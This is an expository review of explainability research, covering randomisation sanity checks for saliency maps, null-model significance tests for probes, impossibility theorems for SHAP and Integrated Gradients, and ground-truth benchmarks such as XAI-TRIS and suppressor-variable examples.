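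There were four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. One kept the signs of the scores and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small windows of the two maps. The fourth summarises the directions of the edges in each block of a map as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), then correlates the histograms of the two maps. A gradient map compared with pure noise scores about zero on all four measures.

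Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights. Training on shuffled labels changed the guided backpropagation maps of digits, but the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

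Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than it sounds, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores fell in the same high-similarity cluster as those of the two methods that failed.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values in the maps. In the maps for one photograph, a junco (a small bird) was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

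Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, where the zeros are black background. Suppose the trained network's gradients are 0.2, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and a random network's are −0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2. Gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.36 and −0.30 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.20 for the random one. Both maps are blank on the background and strong on the object. Their signs are opposite, but a display of absolute values hides this, and the absolute values rank the pixels identically. Over thousands of pixels, random signs will agree about as often as they disagree, so the correlation between the signed maps will be near zero.

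### Why an untrained network outlines objects

Plain gradients involve no such multiplication, but they can also trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that fall on it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform region, the ReLU is either on at all nine positions or off at all nine, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, the ReLU is on at some positions and off at others, so the gradient is different. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

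An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps. The closest matches were the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. An edge detector can also mark parts of an image that seem relevant to the class, such as a bird's head. Someone who expects the network to have recognised the head may then take a map that outlines it as confirmation, although the same lines would appear without a network.

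### Does the method fail, or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can fail the weight test and still be correct. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the trained network ought to depend on the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. If the maps for both networks highlight the digit, they are similar because of the picture, and their similarity is not evidence against the method. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps are made for.

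Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should depend on different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to name the digit. They also paired small ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair came from classes that determined the label (such as espresso or banana), and the other came from classes that did not (such as baboon or payphone). A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate.

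Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these tasks. For an espresso paired with a baboon, the trained network's maps picked out the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld judged this by looking at example maps. Adebayo and colleagues warned against that kind of evidence, but here the design of the task fixed the right answer in advance.

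So guided backpropagation maps do depend on the weights in some cases. But whatever the reason for the similarity, the doctor's map of the bone X-ray would have looked the same if the network had never been trained, so it gives the doctor no evidence about what the network learned from X-rays. It is probably best to run the test on one's own network and kind of image, because a pass or failure on digits may not apply to other images.

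### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which do badly in the weight test, did well at identifying the regions that a trained network's output depended on. They replaced each map's 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with blurred copies. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation lowered the output substantially more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

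One reason for the contradiction lies in the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies a comparison of averages by the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A "method" that ignores the network and prints fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also look a lot like noise. Some of their success may come from that rather than from sensitivity to the weights, and the test cannot separate the two.

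The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't use part of the picture, the output can't depend on that part, however the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in a second group of equal size, and that random weights give the stronger group a positive total. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem which implies that the weaker group then has a larger total with a probability of at most about 6%.

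Some networks, called ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a copy of a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, and the map barely changed. A faithful map should barely change if the network has barely changed, but under the weight test such a small change counts against the map.

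Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a map should depend on the weights. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the map's noise. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

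Their efficient version does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and calculates

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. Entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same score and high if the scores spread over many values. The assumption is that a random network should give a more disordered map, so a larger rise is better. On this measure guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result.

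Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if any change counts as a pass. Part of the dispute over guided backpropagation is therefore about how much change is enough. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves by checking whether their results stayed steady under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. The original test and its two revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where a perfect score is 1, and the revisions often improved on the original only slightly. It would be unwise to choose an attribution method based on any of these rankings.

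### Vision transformers

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods. In a typical case, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports results from randomising only the last three fully connected layers of an older convolutional network, but it mentions the test's published shortcomings and treats it as one diagnostic among others.

The evidence is thinner for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, and some of it consists of pictures rather than measurements. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows maps from a small transformer degrading as its attention layers are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the rank correlation between the maps of a trained transformer and a randomised one was low, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model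 sees". That conclusion doesn't follow, because maps of pure noise would also have produced a low correlation.

Whether a map passes or fails can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from a vision transformer before and after full randomisation. For the model's built-in map, the cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means that two maps have the same proportions, so the map appears clearly to fail by that measure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, when chance alone would give 10%.

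Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their order of importance is reversed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because structure from the input can keep it high after randomisation, and reports rank correlation and the HOG measure. LIME has a similar problem in any architecture, because its patches come from a segmentation of the picture and their outlines would survive in the map even if all the weights were random.

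Maps that depend more on a network's learned weights are not always more accurate. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, examined 11 image networks, including two vision transformers. Starting from a pretrained network made the maps depend more on learned weights but did not consistently bring them closer to the regions people had marked as relevant.

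### What a pass or failure means

If a map stays the same when training is undone, it cannot help find faults in the trained network or show which relationships the network learned from the data. It may still be useful in other ways. An edge map is a good description of a picture, and a map that depends only on the architecture may be informative about the architecture, but neither is evidence of learning.

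Passing the randomisation checks removes only this one objection. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Noise passes them, and Grad-CAM passed both of the original tests even though later experiments showed that it can colour a strip of the image that the network cannot use. The colours in that strip depend on the network's weights, but they don't show what its output depends on.

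### Testing against many random networks

Random networks can produce apparent discoveries in other areas of interpretability too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an analysis of a completely random copy of BERT, a language model. Uncorrected tests found significant correlations between its activations and whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted the answer better than chance. Sparse autoencoders also find features that look interpretable in random transformers.

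Comparing a result with one random network leaves open how much random networks differ from each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes a significance test. The analyst chooses a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The analyst then builds B null models, for example by drawing B sets of random weights, and repeats the entire analysis on each. The p-value is

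p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

If B is 20 and all 20 random networks score below the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches or beats it, p = 2/21, or about 0.095.

If the network under study is no different from the null models, its score and the 20 null scores are 21 draws from the same distribution. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it comes first with a probability of 1/21. Ties count against it, which can only lower that probability. At a threshold of 0.05, only first place is significant, so the false positive rate is at most 4.8%. The same reasoning holds for any number of null models B, because a p-value of k/(B + 1) or less requires one of the top k places out of B + 1.

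The 1 in the numerator counts the observed score. If an analyst left it out and divided by B, an observed score beaten by one of 20 null scores would get p = 0.05 and count as significant. Any observed score ranked first or second among the 21 scores would then pass, so the false positive rate would be about 9.5%.

The test is still valid when B is small, but it is weak. With five null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so no result can be significant at 0.05. Twenty null models are enough for one test. Testing each of the 12 layers of the standard BERT model separately takes at least 239 if the analyst applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so lowers it to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042.

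### Three experiments with probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, using 100 null models for each. All three tasks concern probes rather than heatmaps.

In the sentiment experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the average activations in each layer of BERT. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and measured accuracy on sentences left out of training. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in random copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to those copies. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, from which a probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews.

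The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only the middle layers were significantly more accurate than random networks, and the differences were much smaller than those between the trained network and guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

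The place-name experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model. The probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, and the score was R², the share of the variation in location that the predictions explain. This time the null models kept Pythia's learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, and had random weights only in the layers above.

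The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and they still gave about 0.38 after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the final layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. So Pythia's layers do add geographic information to what the embeddings hold. But anyone who compared the final layer only with chance would have credited those layers with a good deal of information that was already in the embeddings.

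### The null model determines the question

If Pythia's embeddings had been random as well, a significant difference could have come entirely from them. The table lists several null models that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, and the conclusion that a significant result against each would support for a probe or similar analysis.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a significant result suggests |
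|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The activations contain information about the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture | Training added information |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The architecture and the embeddings | The layers above the embeddings added information |
| A partly trained copy | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added information |
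| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular units or directions |

An unsuitable null model can make the test pointless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't remove any information that a linear probe could use, because the probe can learn rotated weights. Rotation is more useful for checking a claim about a single unit, since it mixes each unit with all the others. Several of these null models take little compute, and none of the analyses of an existing network requires retraining it.

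The choice of score matters as much as the null model, especially for heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring a map by the correlation between its values and the real effects of altering the input. Suppose the network is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and altering a feature means setting it to zero. Gradient times input then predicts every effect exactly, whatever the weights are. The trained network and all the random ones would have a correlation of 1, and the p-value would also be 1. The map would fail to reach significance despite being perfectly faithful, because the random networks' maps would be just as faithful.

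## What has been proved about wrong conclusions from attributions?

An attribution map can depend on every weight in a network and still be a poor guide to what the network does. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024, first posted in 2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for rich enough classes of model, no way of reading SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on simple questions, such as whether the output goes up when a feature goes up. Other researchers have since worked out which kinds of model don't have this problem.

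### What the theorem covers

Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant, who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The attribution for income is −0.64, which is easy to misread as meaning that it would not.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, a property of Integrated Gradients, also makes sense when the baseline is a random draw X′, as it usually is in SHAP. The scores then add up to the output minus the average baseline output:

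φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. The proof uses it for models that add up one function per feature, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). There, each feature gets the credit for its own term:

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(X′ⱼ)]

Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP both produce scores that add up in this way. Scores from plain gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM don't generally do so, and the theorem therefore does not cover those methods.

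Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output falls as income rises from its present value, and the alternative is that it rises. A decision rule takes the attributions and returns "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability of "rises" when the output does rise, and its specificity is the probability of "falls" when the output does fall. A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so each figure is the lowest over all the models it applies to. Then, for any rule based on the attributions,

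specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A biased coin that lands on "rises" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 20%, so it already reaches this limit without any information about the model. In terms of errors, the worst-case false positive rate (type I) and the worst-case false negative rate (type II) add up to at least 100%. (The paper's text swaps the labels "type I" and "type II".)

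### Two models with the same attribution

The proof needs only two models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. In the example below, the models have one feature, the input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. Both models are flat up to 0.8 and linear between the values shown.

| Feature value | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
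| Output of the rising model | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output of the falling model | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Each model outputs 0 at the input and 0.64 at both baselines, so any complete method gives the feature a score of −0.64 in both cases. A rule that uses only this score must return "rises" with the same probability p for both models. It is then right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. These add up to at most 1, as the theorem states. Using the prediction as well wouldn't help, because it is 0 for both models.

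The construction works for any local behaviour and any target score. Let r be the desired shape near the input x, and give the model a constant output c everywhere else, ignoring the short stretches that join the two. If the baseline falls outside the neighbourhood with probability q, and baselines inside it contribute m to the average output, then the score is r(x) − m − qc. Setting

c = (r(x) − m − φ) / q

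produces the score φ. With several features, both models can have the same terms for all the others, and linearity then ensures that those scores match too.

One of the recipe's two assumptions is that the baseline sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood. Otherwise q is zero and c has no effect on the score. This assumption fails if every baseline is a small variation on the input, or if the question is about changes large enough to reach all the baselines.

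The other assumption is that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions whose behaviour near the input places no limit on their behaviour elsewhere. Large neural networks can approximate such functions, but linear models can't. If f(x) = wx + b, the attribution is w times the difference between the input and the average baseline, so anyone who knows the baseline can recover the slope exactly.

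Attributions can mislead even for ordinary functions. At the input 1, the curve x² − x has a slope of +1 and the curve −0.22x² − 0.56x has a slope of −1, but with the same two baselines, both have an attribution of about −0.64.

### How often is the sign wrong?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it gives no frequency of errors. To get one, somebody has to say how common each model is. Take the family f(x) = ax² − x, again with the input at 1 and the baseline at −0.8 or 0.8. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. The output there is a − 1 and the average baseline output is 0.64a, so the attribution is

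(a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

For a = 1, this gives an attribution of −0.64, although the slope is +1. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution isn't positive until a is above about 2.78, so the signs disagree between those values. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, it is in that interval about 31% of the time.

That percentage depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Attribution | Attribution for a = 1 | Chance of a wrong sign |
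|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.36a − 1 | −0.64 | 31% |
| Always −0.8 | 0.36a − 1.8 | −1.44 | 31% |
| Always 0.8 | 0.36a − 0.2 | +0.16 | 2% |

Bilodeau and colleagues put the chance of a wrong sign at 25–50%, but the proof in their appendix needs a baseline with an average of zero, a condition they don't state. With a single baseline at 0.8, which breaks this condition, the error rate drops to 2%.

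The curve x² − x falls until x reaches 0.5 and then rises. At the input, x = 1, the output is lower than at −0.8, but it rises as x increases from 1. The attribution correctly describes the comparison with −0.8, but it is a mistake to use it to infer what happens just above 1.

### Tests on trained networks

Attribution methods may be much more reliable on ordinary networks than the theorem implies, because training doesn't select for models that make these methods fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* examines this possibility in experiments with networks trained on tabular data and images, using 10 retrained networks and 20 examples.

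They cover two end tasks, meaning things somebody would want to do with the scores. One is algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better result, as the loan applicant wants. The other is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether the output depends on a feature it ought to ignore. Experimenters can find the right answer for both by changing the feature and running the model.

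The comparison includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as well as plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. For each method, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as the score threshold changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a perfect method reaches 100% on both measures. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did no better than guessing, so the failure also occurs in functions that were not designed to cause it. Twenty examples are too few to rank the methods precisely, and the results apply only to these two tasks.

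### Querying the model directly

Once the question is precise, an alternative to interpreting an attribution is to change the feature and run the model again. For x² − x, the output is 0 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 1.1, so a small increase in x raises the output. One extra run is enough to show this, whereas the attribution of −0.64 wrongly suggested that the output would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and found that it can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

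The cost depends on how much of the input space the question covers. Suppose the applicant asks whether any income within a certain range would bring the score above the threshold for a loan, and that a share r of the range would. The chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ, so keeping that chance below α requires

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − r)

If a tenth of the range would work, 29 queries give a 95% chance of finding a value that works. That is far fewer than the 1,000 altered images LIME uses by default for a single map.

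Changing several features together takes many more queries. If the successful region takes up a tenth of the range in each of three features, it fills only a thousandth of the space, and the number of queries rises to about 3,000. With ten features it would be about 30 billion. The number can also rise when the output peaks in a corner of the space, because part of the successful region can then lie outside the allowed ranges. With three features, as little as an eighth of the region may remain, raising the number of queries from about 3,000 to about 24,000. The paper assumes that the peak is not near an edge or corner, so its formula for the number of queries doesn't cover this case.

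A single query that finds a higher output proves that one exists, while a long run of failures shows only that random sampling would probably have found a region of the assumed size if there were one. One extra run is enough to test one patch of an X-ray with one stated replacement, but querying can't give a complete answer about every combination of pixels.

### When small changes make gradients reliable

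A gradient is the right tool for a small enough change, but how small is small enough depends on the model. If the slope at the input is s > 0 and the slope changes at a rate of at most K, then lowering the feature by δ lowers the output by at least

sδ − ½Kδ²

This is positive as long as δ is below 2s/K. For x² − x at x = 1, s is 1 and K is 2, so the sign of the gradient is reliable for decreases in x of less than 1. It fails for a decrease of exactly 1, because the output is the same at x = 0 as at x = 1.

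Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly describe a model's behaviour in small neighbourhoods, but the result requires a single neighbourhood size, δ, that works for every model in the class. Without a limit on curvature, no such size exists, because for any δ some model's output reverses direction within that distance. An auditor who knows only that a model is differentiable therefore can't tell how far from an input its gradient can be trusted.

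Smoothness helps complete methods as well. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models with inputs between 0 and 1, the axioms of completeness, linearity and sensitivity force the scores to be close to gradient times input. It also extends the result to ReLU networks by approximating them with smooth functions. For 0.1x² + x at x = 1, with a baseline of zero, a complete method gives 1.1 and gradient times input gives 1.2. For x² − x, which is more curved, they give 0 and 1. The worst case is therefore far from typical for nearly linear models, but a user still needs evidence that their model is nearly linear.

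### Which models make explanations informative?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) develop this dependence on the model class into a general theory for tabular data. They start with all the functions a user considers possible. The prediction at one input rules out some of them, and an explanation of that prediction may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone would allow.

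| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slopes; all polynomials | Functions with limits on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of bounded depth |
| Some input with a different label | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of bounded depth |
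| The nearest input with a different label | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The proof for gradients resembles the earlier construction. For any function and any finite sample of other inputs, one can bend the function in a tiny region around the explained input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its value at any sample point. Adding tiny wiggles to a straight line is enough to make its gradient uninformative, even if the wiggles don't visibly change the predictions.

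The nearest input with a different label does better because every closer input must have the original label. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input without proving it is the nearest, so its results belong in the third row of the table.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and SHAP remain uninformative for the same rich classes of functions after any finite number of explanations, because one can adjust the function separately around each explained input.

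Their standard is strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. A gradient might still make one function much more probable than another, but they leave arguments of that kind to future research. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes a few patterns in a tiny neighbourhood. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is useful. Günther and colleagues still regard explanations as helpful heuristics for debugging and exploring data, and they limit their warning to high-risk decisions. That distinction seems right, because an engineer can check a misleading hint by running the model, while a loan applicant usually can't.

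The gradient theorem's guarantee does not cover ordinary ReLU networks. It requires a limit on how fast a network's slopes change, and the slopes of a ReLU network jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

### Zero scores for features that matter

A SHAP score of zero can mislead even if it is zero for every example in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed cases of this by exploiting the way SHAP mixes features from different examples. The effect already appears in the function

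f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

with four equally common data points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). On these points the output always equals x₁. Consider SHAP's calculation at (1, 0), where the output is 1 and the average output is 0.

If x₁ joins first, SHAP fixes it at 1 and draws x₂ from the data. The average of x₂² is ½, so the expected output is 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, and x₁ gets −1. If x₁ joins second, x₂ is already fixed at 0 and the expected output is 0, so adding x₁ raises it to 1. The score of x₁ is the average of −1 and 1, which is zero. It is also zero at the other three points, and x₂ gets all the credit. A scientist who discarded x₁ because of its zero scores would lose the variable that equals the output on every example.

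The cancellation comes from inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data but which SHAP evaluates anyway. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that including such inputs in the average fixes the problem. Their method shuffles each column of the data table independently, calculates SHAP values for the shuffled rows and averages their sizes. In the example, the average for x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5. If a feature's average is small after shuffling, that feature can safely be dropped. This guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however badly it approximates the exact values. It is one of the few positive guarantees in this area, but it concerns a feature's role across all the shuffled data, so it doesn't validate the map for a single patient or photograph.

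*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only relevant feature and nonzero scores to irrelevant ones. This happens even though some of these models are Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steeply their output can change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scoring whole groups can succeed. For example, no additive model fits x₁x₂, but at (2, 3) a single score of 6 for the pair is exact if it counts only when both inputs are intact.

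### Related impossibility results

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different theorem, about ranking features when some of them are correlated. Of two equally good models trained with different random seeds, one may rely more on income and the other more on debt. A ranking that stays the same for both models and doesn't allow ties must then be wrong about one of them. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that it puts every pair of features in order. The computer proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

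In their introduction, Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can conclude from such methods.

Attributions to a network's internal activations have a similar problem if the only evidence is recordings. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) considers activations that occupy only a flat region of the space of possible activations, as any small enough set of recordings must. For example, 100 recordings span at most 99 dimensions, while a layer may have thousands. Suppose an intervention pushes the activations partly out of that region. One can add a term to the function from activations to outputs that is zero throughout the region and has any slope t outside it. Adding this term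 leaves every recording the same but changes the attribution by t times a positive constant, so the attribution can take any value.

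## How often do maps highlight the wrong features when the answer is known?

The proofs show that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do in trained networks. To count errors, researchers need cases where they already know which features matter. They can draw artificial images in which only one shape differs between the classes, plant a shortcut such as a watermark in real photographs, or set a network's weights by hand. They can also train a network to have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a particular answer. The measured error rates vary widely, partly because the benchmarks use different definitions of a relevant feature.

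### Tetrominoes on noise

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made grey 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. Networks had to sort the images into two classes. There were four versions of the problem, each with 40,000 images per background.

| Problem | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
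| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but the shape scales the background |
| Rigid | A T or an L in a random place, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

Each problem came with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel has an independent random value; correlated noise, which is white noise blurred so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other; and a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. The models were a single-layer linear model (for the linear problem only), a network of four fully connected layers and a small convolutional network. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until average test accuracy was at least 80%, and the final accuracies ranged from 86% to 100%.

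The test covered sixteen attribution methods, including plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and several versions of SHAP. It compared them with four maps made without the network: the outputs of two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers and the image itself.

The relevant pixels are those of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative problems, both places count in every image, because an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right. Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of each map's scores and compared them with the relevant pixels in three ways:

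precision = share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are relevant, where k is the number of relevant pixels

importance mass accuracy = total score on relevant pixels / total score on all pixels

earth mover's score = 1 − (average distance the scores must move to match the relevant pixels) / (largest distance between two pixels)

Importance mass accuracy is the metric closest to an error rate. A value of 0.3 means 70% of the map's total score is on irrelevant pixels. Two shapes of 256 pixels each cover 12.5% of the image, so a uniformly bright map would get about 0.125. The earth mover's score is more lenient. Opposite corners of the image are about 89 pixels apart, so a map that puts all its importance 10 pixels from the right place still gets 1 − 10/89 = 0.89.

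### Where an edge filter did better

Clark and colleagues found that no method scored best in every setting. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR problems with correlated noise. On the rigid problem, it scored best for the fully connected network and almost the best for the convolutional one.

| Method | Result in XAI-TRIS |
|---|---|
| LIME | Poor on every problem; better in a version with images of 8 by 8 pixels |
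| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Strong on the linear and XOR problems with white noise; weak on several others, including the rigid problem |
| Permutation feature importance | Strong on many problems with the convolutional network; poor with the fully connected one |
| Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Shapley sampling | Very similar to each other in most cases |

(PatternNet and PatternAttribution use patterns in the training data to separate signal from noise. Permutation feature importance measures how much worse the predictions get when a feature's values are shuffled.)

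However, most methods beat the four comparison maps on precision for most combinations of network and problem. So the paper's conclusion that popular methods often can't significantly outperform edge filters or random maps depends on which score is used.

In most cases, maps were worse with correlated noise than with white noise. The drop in importance mass accuracy was clearest on the rigid problem. Clark and colleagues attribute the worse results to suppressor variables, but the shape's weight in the mixture also fell, from 0.575 with white noise to 0.375 with correlated noise on the rigid problem, and from 0.64 to 0.04 on the multiplicative problem. Only the XOR problem had the same weight, 0.1, with both, so fainter shapes may have caused some of the drop on the other problems.

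### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with a signal s and independent noise d:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best model for recovering the signal is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives 4 and −3. In absolute terms, x₂ gets 3/7 (43%) of the total score, although it contains no information about the signal. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP give the same scores if they use zero for an absent feature. The percentage depends on the noise in each example.

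| Signal | Noise | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Share of absolute score on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Gjølbye and colleagues mention a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain. For the best predictions, the model may also need a recording of noise from an unaffected region, and a map could then highlight both regions. In XAI-TRIS, a background pixel just outside a T shares some of its blurred noise with pixels inside the T, so a network can use that background pixel in the same way.

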